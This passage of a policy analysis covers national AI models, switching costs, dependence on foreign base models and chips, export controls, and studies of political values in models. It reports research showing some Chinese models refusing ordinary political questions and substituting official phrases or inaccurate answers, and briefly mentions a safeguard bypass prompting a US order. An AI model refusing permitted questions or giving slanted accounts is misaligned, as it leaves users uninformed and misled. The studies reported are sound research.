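A language model probably has a smaller $w$ and $c$. People give it instructions in ordinary language, so they have little to relearn, and they can read its answers without using the same model. Many suppliers' APIs accept requests from programs in nearly the same format. To switch suppliers in a simple program, a developer may need to change only a web address, an access key and the model's name.

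| Source of cost | Changing an operating system | Changing a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' skills | Learn new menus and programs | Little to learn, though carefully worded prompts may need changes |
| Applications | Port or replace them | Change the connection, then test the results |
| Past work | Convert files and templates | Text is easy to move; a supplier's stored memory of the user may not be |
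| Colleagues | Formats and programs must match | Mostly unaffected |
| Automated work | Rewrite scripts and management tools | Rebuild and retest agents |
| Equipment | Find drivers for printers and other devices | None for an online service; chips matter to anyone running the model |

If $w$ is 2 and $c$ is 0.5, staying with the foreign model gives 11.8 and switching gives 9.7. The shortfall is only 2.1, compared with 19 for the operating system. A modest advantage, such as better answers in the national language, might make up for it.

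It's therefore surprising that *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute report, gives strong network effects as one reason AI infrastructure will remain concentrated. Its other reasons, economies of scale and the cost of computing power, are more convincing for the models themselves. A developer with many customers can spread the cost of training over them and spend more on the next model. That improves quality, $q$, even if users don't care what anyone else uses. Arthur's theory covers this too, since it allows increasing returns to come from production as well as demand.

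The quality term may be the main problem for a national model. Suppose the national model matches the best foreign one when it comes out, and the foreign developer then releases one that is 3 units better. The shortfall rises from 2.1 to 5.1, and it keeps growing unless the national team improves at the same pace. Low switching costs help a national model win users but also make it easy for them to leave, so a government that paid for one good model might lose its users a year later.

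Switching costs may also rise as people use models for more than conversation. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. If a job has 50 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of jobs. At 98%, it finishes about 36%. A company can't assume that a new model with a similar score on general tests will do equally well on the company's own tasks, so it has to test the new model on them. It may also have to replace tools that work only with the old supplier.

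Accumulated history has a similar effect. A service that remembers a user's projects and preferences becomes more useful over time, and a new one starts without that knowledge. Users may be able to export old conversations, but another model may not make the same use of them. If agents and history raised $c$ from 0.5 to 6, the shortfall at equal quality would be 7.6, still far below 19 but large enough to keep many users from switching to a national model that is only as good as their current one.

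Katz and Shapiro's results suggest that smaller suppliers will copy the leader's API, because that makes it easier for customers to try their models. Leaders have more reason to add memory and agent features that work only in their own products. Song and colleagues recommend that governments build interoperable systems that let them change suppliers, and Tanner and colleagues recommend putting portability into technical standards and purchasing rules. Both recommendations would keep $c$ low, but they would not help a national model that users leave because it is worse.

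### Users may be free when builders are not

Builders, the teams that make national models, depend on different things than users do, and these dependencies can remain strong even if users can switch models in minutes.

A small team could assemble a Linux distribution cheaply, and the main difficulty for national operating systems was persuading people to use them. National AI models have nearly the opposite problem. People can try one in a browser without giving up the model they already use, but it is hard to make one good enough that they stay.

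Few countries can afford to pretrain a leading model for each new generation. Song and colleagues report that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. The rest have to rent computing power abroad, train something smaller, or start from an open-weight model. A team that starts from an open-weight model can reuse its training examples and tests on a different base model later, so it is not tied to one foreign developer, but it still depends on the few companies that can afford to make good base models and choose to publish the weights.

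Dependence on chips resembles QWERTY more closely. Developers program NVIDIA's chips with the company's own software, CUDA, which engineers have learned and many other tools rely on. A rival chip must therefore run existing programs well or be good enough to justify rewriting them. In David's terms, the parts have to fit together, and the engineers' skills are an investment that is expensive to replace. Chatbot users don't notice this dependence, but a national laboratory may have to plan its whole budget around it.

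Shared training text is a less visible constraint. Developers in different countries draw on much of the same public web, where English is overrepresented. A language with plenty of online text gets better models, and better models lead people to write and work in it more, which adds more text. This feedback could strengthen English's position even if no company dominated the market. A national builder can add local material, but may not have enough to replace the shared text. Changing supplier would not help much if the new supplier's model was trained on similar text.

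Buying a service with a national label may not help either. Song and colleagues describe companies selling "sovereignty as a service", such as local data centres and legal safeguards around a foreign system. They argue that some of these offers appear to give control while increasing dependence. France's Court of Auditors raised a similar objection to running Microsoft's products in a French data centre.

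If lock-in is weak for users but strong for builders, a country could have many competing national models that all depend on the same few foreign developers. Its citizens could switch models every week and still be using ones built on the same base model.

### A formal model of sovereignty and openness

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, approach the problem from a government's point of view. Both work at the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They ask how a government should divide a limited budget and how open it should be to foreign technology. Their measure of sovereignty is a weighted average:

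$$S = \omega_D D + \omega_C C + \omega_M M + \omega_N N.$$

$D$ is control of data, $C$ is computing infrastructure, $M$ is control of models, and $N$ is "normative alignment", meaning that AI reflects local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights $\omega$ represent the government's priorities.

Spending has diminishing returns. For values, for example, $N = 1 - e^{-a_N x_N}$, where $x_N$ is spending and $a_N$ is how effectively the country uses it. If a certain budget raises $N$ to 0.63, doubling it raises $N$ only to 0.86. Control of models also depends on having data and computing power together:

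$$M = \min\{1,\; 1 - e^{-a_M x_M} + \theta D C\}.$$

With $\theta = 0.4$, a country that scores 0.5 on both data and computing adds 0.1 to $M$. If its computing score is only 0.1, it adds 0.02. The government should divide its spending among the four areas so that another unit would raise $S$ equally in each, and spend nothing on any area where even the first unit isn't worth its cost.

Openness, $O$, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign technology and research. The government chooses its spending and its openness to maximise

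$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,g\ln(1+kO) - \lambda pO.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness, $g$ and $k$ set the benefits of openness, $p$ is the exposure it creates, and $\lambda$ is how much the government minds that exposure. The best level of openness is where a little more would bring as much extra risk as benefit:

$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}.$$

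If the result is below 0 or above 1, the government chooses 0 or 1.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or openness is rarely best, and that most countries should choose "managed interdependence". But their formula can't show this without realistic values for its parameters. With $g = 1$, $k = 4$ and $\lambda p = 0.5$, a government should open up completely at $\alpha = 0.3$, choose an openness of 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.35 at $\alpha = 0.7$, and isolate itself completely at $\alpha = 0.9$. Singh and Sengupta assume that the benefits of openness level off while its risks rise in a straight line, which makes a middle answer possible but does not make it likely.

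Singh and Sengupta's advice for India is sensible on other grounds. They recommend adapting models for areas such as health and farming rather than trying to build one of the world's best. They would keep foreign partnerships, run sensitive public services on domestic machines, and write exit terms into contracts. They also use estimates that raising a rupee of public money costs India's economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, they calculate that spending must return 2.2 to 3.1 units of sovereignty per rupee. Applying that test requires first deciding what a unit of sovereignty is worth in rupees.

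For Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, they assume a high $\alpha$ and still recommend a middle level of openness. A higher $\alpha$ lowers $O^*$ in the formula, so the recommendation holds only if safeguards reduce the risk enough to compensate. They give no estimates showing whether the safeguards do this.

The model also leaves out most of what made operating systems hard to replace. It has no users, network effects or switching costs, and it covers a single period, so an early choice can't restrict later ones. Its sovereignty measure does not include openness. The model therefore can't show whether downloading a foreign base model makes it cheaper to gain control of a model, or increases dependence on the developer in the next generation. Singh and Sengupta discuss this only in words, warning that updates, user feedback and outside services could gradually make a sovereign model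 dependent on foreign suppliers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) outlines a qualitative model in which such effects could build up over time.

The treatment of values is just as restrictive. Because $S$ is an average, a government can make up for a model with foreign values by buying more chips. $N$ also rises with government spending on it, no matter who made the underlying model. The equations therefore assume that a country can buy local values separately from control of the model, although a base model may be hard to change.

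## Records of what national AI models are built on and who uses them

National models differ widely in how much of their training happened at home, though governments and companies call all of them sovereign. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed smaller companies around the world that sell under that label. All their examples depended on something foreign, such as NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's cloud or another country's language model. The review was selective, so it can't show how common each kind of dependence is. Their institute at Stanford University has taken money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, though the findings aren't favorable to those companies.

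### How much of the training is local

Switzerland's Apertus is among the most thoroughly local national models. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on a Swiss supercomputer that uses NVIDIA chips. The training data was 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of public text, about 40% of it in languages other than English, and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. The developers also published the code and the steps for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on.

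Most other teams that train from scratch publish the weights but not the training text. The Indian company Sarvam is now one of them, but its Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, was a post-trained version of Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. Sarvam reported average gains of about 20% over the base model on Indian-language tests, but critics asked why a company the government had chosen to build a national model was starting from a French one. In February 2026, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch.

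Singapore, by contrast, moved from training its own models to building on foreign ones. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, began its SEA-LION project partly to avoid a West Coast American bias, and trained the first models from scratch in 2023. For later versions, it further pretrained Llama and Gemma, from the West Coast companies Meta and Google. In November 2025, it added a version based on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

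A derivative model can also be the base for another. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat and its partners built a first version of Sahabat-AI on a SEA-LION model, which AI Singapore had built on Gemma. An Indonesian ministry using that version would depend on work done in California, Singapore and Jakarta.

The table sorts eight models from most to least local training.

| Model | Base | Training data | Training chips | Licence |
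| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | None | 15 trillion tokens, with the steps for rebuilding the collection | NVIDIA GH200 | Apache 2.0 |
| Solar Open 100B, South Korea | None | About 20 trillion tokens, unpublished | NVIDIA B200 | The developer's variant of Apache 2.0 |
| Sarvam 105B, India | None | About 12 trillion tokens, unpublished | NVIDIA H100 | Apache 2.0 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B, Singapore | Gemma 2 | About 200 billion further tokens | NVIDIA H100 | Google's Gemma terms |
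| SEA-LION v4 32B, Singapore | Qwen3 | About 100 billion further tokens | Unclear | Apache 2.0 for the base |
| Sahabat-AI v1 9B, Indonesia | SEA-LION v3 | About 50 billion further tokens | NVIDIA H100 | Google's Gemma terms |
| Sarvam-M 24B, India | Mistral Small 3.1 | Post-training examples and problems with checkable answers | Unclear | Apache 2.0 |
| K2 Think v1 32B, United Arab Emirates | Qwen2.5 | Post-training examples and problems with checkable answers | Unclear | Apache 2.0 |

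A rough formula shows how far apart these models are. Training takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model that is $6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12})$, or about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. The further pretraining of the Qwen-based SEA-LION took about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$, less than a three-hundredth as much. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so Singapore's 100 billion made up about 0.3% of the text the finished model had seen. That small share may affect the model's answers more than its size suggests, because it came last and was carefully chosen.

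Many teams start from somebody else's model because it saves money. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that the Hong Kong company Votee trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a rented NVIDIA chip, that would buy 125,000 chip-hours, compared with the about six million used to train the larger Apertus model.

Some buyers even have a foreign company adapt the model for them. In September 2026 Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it.

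Teams can also become less dependent on other developers' models over time. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists K2 Think among the national systems built on Qwen, which is right for the first version. For the second version, in January 2026, the Emirati developers used a base model they had pretrained themselves. Sarvam also switched to its own base model within a year. Both teams had access to large amounts of computing power, which most national teams lack.

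### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea has made local training a condition of public support. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for the status of national model and gave them funding, computing power and data centre support. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The models had to be Korean "from scratch", but people disagreed about what that meant.

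On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of a rival company, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Ko had compared a particular set of weights in the two models, the ones that rescale signals between layers, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%. For two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$, this measure is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

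The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated and scattered around zero. But rescaling weights usually start at 1 and remain positive. If two unrelated lists each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of $s$, their cosine similarity is about $1/(1+s^2)$, which is 97% when $s = 0.18$. Two teams working independently could therefore get Ko's result.

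Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model. It pointed out that the rescaling weights were a tiny fraction of the model's weights and that unrelated models also looked similar on this measure. Ko apologised soon afterwards.

The case against Naver was much stronger. Its model's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers a language model can process, closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity was 99.5%, and the correlation was 99%. Correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it avoids the problem with Ko's comparison. Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder but described this as an engineering choice about one component and said the central language model was its own.

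In mid-January the ministry eliminated Naver for failing the independence test and NC AI for its scores. It said teams could use published designs but had to train their models from newly initialised weights. This rule let SK Telecom continue even though its model's design resembled one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The rule is reasonable and fairly easy to enforce, because a team can produce its logs. But compliance is little evidence of whose values a model carries, since a team could follow the rule and still train on text generated by foreign models.

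The ministry later added another start-up, Motif Technologies, to the contest, then dropped it in August. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif was eliminated despite strong results on international tests. Motif had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

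The ministry gave 40 points for tests, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' ratings, according to An (2026), *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* ("LG AI Research, SKT and Upstage are the final three"). The best and worst teams were 4.0 points apart on tests, 2.4 on experts' judgement and 5.0 on users' ratings, so a start-up could lead on an international index and still finish last.

The government will give the three remaining teams more NVIDIA B200 chips. It plans to choose the final two early in 2027, according to Park (2026), *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출* ("Upstage, LG and SKT reach the final stage"). The winners will not depend on foreign base models, but they will still depend on NVIDIA, an American company, for chips.

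### Which countries' open-weight models people download and modify

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, an American website that records downloads and lets developers state which model they started from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the site's download history up to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. In the last year of that period, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and models from American companies for 15.8%. The rest were downloads of models from other countries or from people and groups with no clear corporate or national affiliation, many of whom had repackaged someone else's model.

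The Chinese lead was larger among new derivatives. In September 2025, about 63% of the new derivative models on the site were built on Chinese models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expected the spread of Chinese models to change which countries others rely on for technology, and asked policymakers to look more closely at how people use these models.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test may download a model every hour. Hugging Face also cannot count people who use a model through a website or app. Most derivatives are hobby projects or compressed copies, so the 63% figure does not mean that 63% of national models have a Chinese base.

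Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that companies adapting models to local languages still relied mostly on American open-weight models. Both findings can be true. A national project takes a year or more, so models in service in 2026 often reflect choices made when Llama and Gemma were the obvious bases. Singapore's change to Qwen may be an early sign of what newer projects will choose, but there is no complete list of national models and their bases to check this against.

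The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A national team that wants the strongest available base model in late 2026 will therefore usually consider a Chinese one.

Figures for paid and commercial use differ depending on whose use they cover. On OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often look for low prices. Among American businesses that have built AI into their products or operations, three providers account for about 88% of use through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight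 AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and benefits if readers find that concentration alarming.

### Who uses national models

Very little is known about how many people use national models. Counterpoint estimates HarmonyOS's share of phone sales every quarter, but nobody publishes comparable estimates of national models' share of chatbot use. The developers of Apertus, SEA-LION and K2 Think do not appear to publish regular user counts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, almost 90 times the population of Switzerland, where Apertus was developed.

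App rankings don't show how many people use Korean models, even though several companies in South Korea have popular AI apps. SK Telecom's assistant, for example, has offered foreign models alongside the company's own, so its user count may include people who use only the foreign ones. The national contest included user ratings, which averaged 17.6 points out of 25, but these measured how much testers liked the models rather than how many people used them.

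Two days after Sarvam-M's release, Deedy Das, an American investor, pointed out that Hugging Face showed only 23 downloads. That count left out people using Sarvam's own website and covered too short a time to conclude much from. But it did show that the national label had not by itself drawn a rush of developers.

Distribution may matter more than the national label, as it did for Huawei. Upstage plans to offer its model to the public through Daum, one of South Korea's main web portals, according to An and Seo (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* ("LG, SKT and Upstage clear the second hurdle to become the national AI"). People who search on Daum might then use a Korean model without having chosen one, but no results are available yet.

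The number of public users may also be the wrong measure for some projects. Votee's founder, Pak-Sun Ting, told Gordon that governments are the most likely customers for sovereign models and don't need the most powerful ones. A model that summarises police reports in Cantonese could be worth its cost with a few thousand users. But a model that few citizens talk to can't do much to spread national values among them, whatever it says.

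### The case for continuity of access

The best argument for national models, which has little to do with values, is that a foreign supplier or its government can cut off a service a country depends on. Ting said nobody should want to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off".

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

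The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The government also got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice and notes that the government has not published the rules. A foreign ministry therefore can't predict which models it might lose access to.

Other developers used the episode in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and emphasised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as responses to the American order, though they oppose export controls and so have a reason to stress the damage. Training a model takes longer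 than a day or two, so the order could have changed only the timing and the advertising.

Chatbot users could switch models easily, but 19 days is a long time for a hospital or tax office to do without an agent built around Fable 5. Foreign governments also had to consider that the next order might cover more models or last longer. At a panel in Washington later that month, Saif Khan, a policy specialist, said he was hearing many more calls for AI sovereignty. He expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

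That reaction is a reason for governments to have a model they can run themselves, though it doesn't have to be a national one. A ministry running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would have been as safe from the June order as one running Apertus, and would probably have had a more capable model. Training a model domestically becomes more useful if the supply of new open weights is also at risk.

### What a holder of downloaded weights keeps and loses

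Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. The weights don't expire, so anyone with a copy can keep using it, even offline, for as long as they have suitable machines.

The licence can still matter. Apache 2.0, which covers most of the models in the table, grants permanent rights to anyone who follows its terms. Google's terms for Gemma 2 and 3 let the company restrict uses it believes break its rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to developers based in the European Union, because the models process images as well as text. Google and Meta could not erase a government's copy, but the government may not want to run public services on a model it has no clear right to use.

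| Event | User of a foreign online service | Holder of foreign weights | Team that pretrained its own model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign government ends access | Loses the model at once | Keeps the copy | Keeps the model |
| Developers stop publishing weights | May still rent newer models | Has to stay with an ageing model or rent | Can train a successor, though perhaps a weaker one |
| Sales of foreign chips stop | May still rent | Can use existing machines until they fail | Can use existing machines, but may lack enough for another model |
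| Someone finds a dangerous flaw | Waits for the supplier's fix | Has to retrain or filter the model | Has to do the same, but knows how the model was trained |

A small model's weights are also much cheaper to hold than those of one of the best models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which nearly fills the memory of eight NVIDIA B200 chips and leaves little for processing text. With the same compression, Sarvam-M would take up 12 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming PC. A country that wants to provide Kimi K3 to its whole civil service needs many such groups of chips, and American export rules can delay their delivery. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues report that these rules delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

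An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold to Ethiopia. The weights cost almost nothing but are useless without hardware and services, which a country may end up depending on. The comparison fits a country that buys a complete Chinese system better than one that runs Qwen on its own NVIDIA chips.

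A downloaded model also becomes outdated, because it has no information about new laws or events unless its holder supplies it, and because competing models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin. If new open-weight releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same rate, a holder would be 16 to 19 months behind after a year. That gap would matter for defending a network against attackers with newer models, though it might not matter for summarising letters.

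### Whether new open weights will keep coming

Publishing weights has been a deliberate policy in China, and that policy could change. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that it has suited the government because it makes up for a shortage of computing power, gives Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for, and takes advantage of the lack of American legal tools for regulating published weights. None of these reasons requires the government to let companies publish their most powerful models.

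In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the American think tank CNAS. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) connects the discussions to worries about the models' hacking abilities, which had also prompted the American order. In August, Cheung and Wang expected three tiers, with basic models released freely, advanced ones subject to a security review, and the most sensitive confined to China.

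China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. They cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They exempt access through websites, apps and APIs, as well as technology that is already public. The ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The public could comment until 15 November.

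The American order cut foreigners off from an online service, whereas China's draft would leave online services alone and regulate the transfer of the models themselves. A business that rents a Chinese model might notice no difference, but a national team waiting for the next Qwen might find that Alibaba needs a licence to publish it. The effect would depend on how freely the ministry grants licences.

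Vivek Chilukuri examines the consequences for sovereignty in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, and calls the draft a signal of "a potential shift" in Beijing's support for open weights. That caution is warranted because the draft exempts existing releases and makes some allowance for future ones. The worst case for builders of national models is that Chinese companies continue to publish small models but withhold their best ones.

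American companies could fill some of the gap, and Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. But the United States has also considered restrictions. In July, some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied that Anthropic, which he runs, had ever asked for a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. That qualification is important for national teams because governments are more likely to consider stronger base models dangerous.

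A country that adapts foreign models can prepare for a shortage by keeping copies of several good ones. A few countries can also maintain a team that knows how to pretrain models. Switzerland's team could make another Apertus without asking Alibaba or Google, if it could still buy or rent enough chips. The new model might be well behind the best foreign ones, but that would matter less if those were no longer available.

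## Comparisons of the values that models from different countries express

Researchers disagree about how much a model's country of origin shows in its answers. Some found clear differences between American, Chinese, Russian and Arab models. Others gave dozens of models the same questionnaire and could not tell from the answers where the models came from. The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers asked about and partly from how they measured differences between models.

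### Descriptions of political figures

A model's answer to a direct question about its opinions often changes with the wording. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, therefore asked 19 models to describe people instead. They chose 3,991 politicians, activists, thinkers and other politically important people born after 1850, and asked about them in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

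The researchers first gave each model a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and judged how the writer probably felt about Snowden, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers had tagged each person with political themes, such as equality or nationalisation, and compared the average ratings for 61 of these tags.

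Western models described people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and peace relatively favourably. Russian models favoured people associated with Russia or the Soviet Union, traditional morality and nationalisation. Chinese models were particularly critical of opponents of the Chinese state. The models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities.

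The contrast was sharper when language and origin changed together. American models in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models did in Chinese. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. Users in Boston and Beijing may well see this contrast, but it does not show how much comes from the developer and how much from the language. Buyl and colleagues also examined each separately and found that both affected the ratings, generally in similar directions.

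Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market, while Alibaba may want Qwen to beat Western models on international leaderboards.

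Teuken, a German model among the 19, is a fairly direct test of the hope behind national models, because its developers designed it to reflect European values better than models trained mostly on English. In French and Spanish, it stood out at the progressive end of the range. This fits the developers' aim, but Teuken has only 7 billion parameters, and a weak model's descriptions might also get unusual scores.

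Each model graded its own descriptions, which weakens the method. Two models could write the same text about Snowden and grade it differently, which would look like a difference in how they describe him. The list of people also contains many Americans and few Africans. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter because so many people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

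### China's content rules

China requires some of these differences by law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, or that harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing the service. Companies that break the rules face penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

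Technical standards turn these principles into a test, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia that studies Asia. A company must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within the approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

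Officials also check on companies after they release a model. They ran a campaign against AI misuse from April to July 2025, and reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for political content.

### Refusals and official phrases

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the government had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that it had blocked individually. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

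When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when they didn't refuse.

Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this comparison. But the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was about 8%, within the American range. The gap between the countries is therefore much clearer for refusals than for errors.

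Pan and Xu considered explanations other than government pressure. One was that Chinese text has been censored for decades, so a model trained on it may lack the facts. If that were the whole explanation, a Chinese model should do much better in English. The Chinese models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Another explanation was that Chinese developers had fewer resources or different customers. That should affect harmless questions as well, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

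Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one whose version dated from before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests that the rules caused the refusals, though ChatGLM's origin in a university may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish cause. The companies whose models they compared differ in many ways besides the rules they follow.

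The rules may affect answers that have little to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from food to the treatment of the political opposition. Asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. Questions about food, geography and history caused few problems. On human rights, protests or press freedom, some answers dropped the country in the question and recited official Chinese phrases, regardless of that country's relations with China.

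Another model, Anthropic's Claude, scored how far each answer had drifted towards China. The table gives the share in which official Chinese content replaced much or all of the answer.

| Model | Ten most affected topics, in English | The same topics, in Mandarin | All questions about Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% | 97.5% |
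| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

All four companies work under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why Kimi's figure in English was five times GLM's. The models were more alike on Taiwan. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

The exact percentages should be treated with caution because CEIAS asked each question once per model and language, and relied on AI scoring without a full panel of human judges. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, which may pass a request to hosts that add their own instructions or run altered versions, so the same model might answer differently on its developer's website. CEIAS also didn't test any models from outside China for comparison. Some topics are hard to score as well. For example, many governments officially accept Beijing's position on Taiwan, so an accurate account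 of their policy will sound somewhat like a Chinese statement.

### Moral values and Swiss politics

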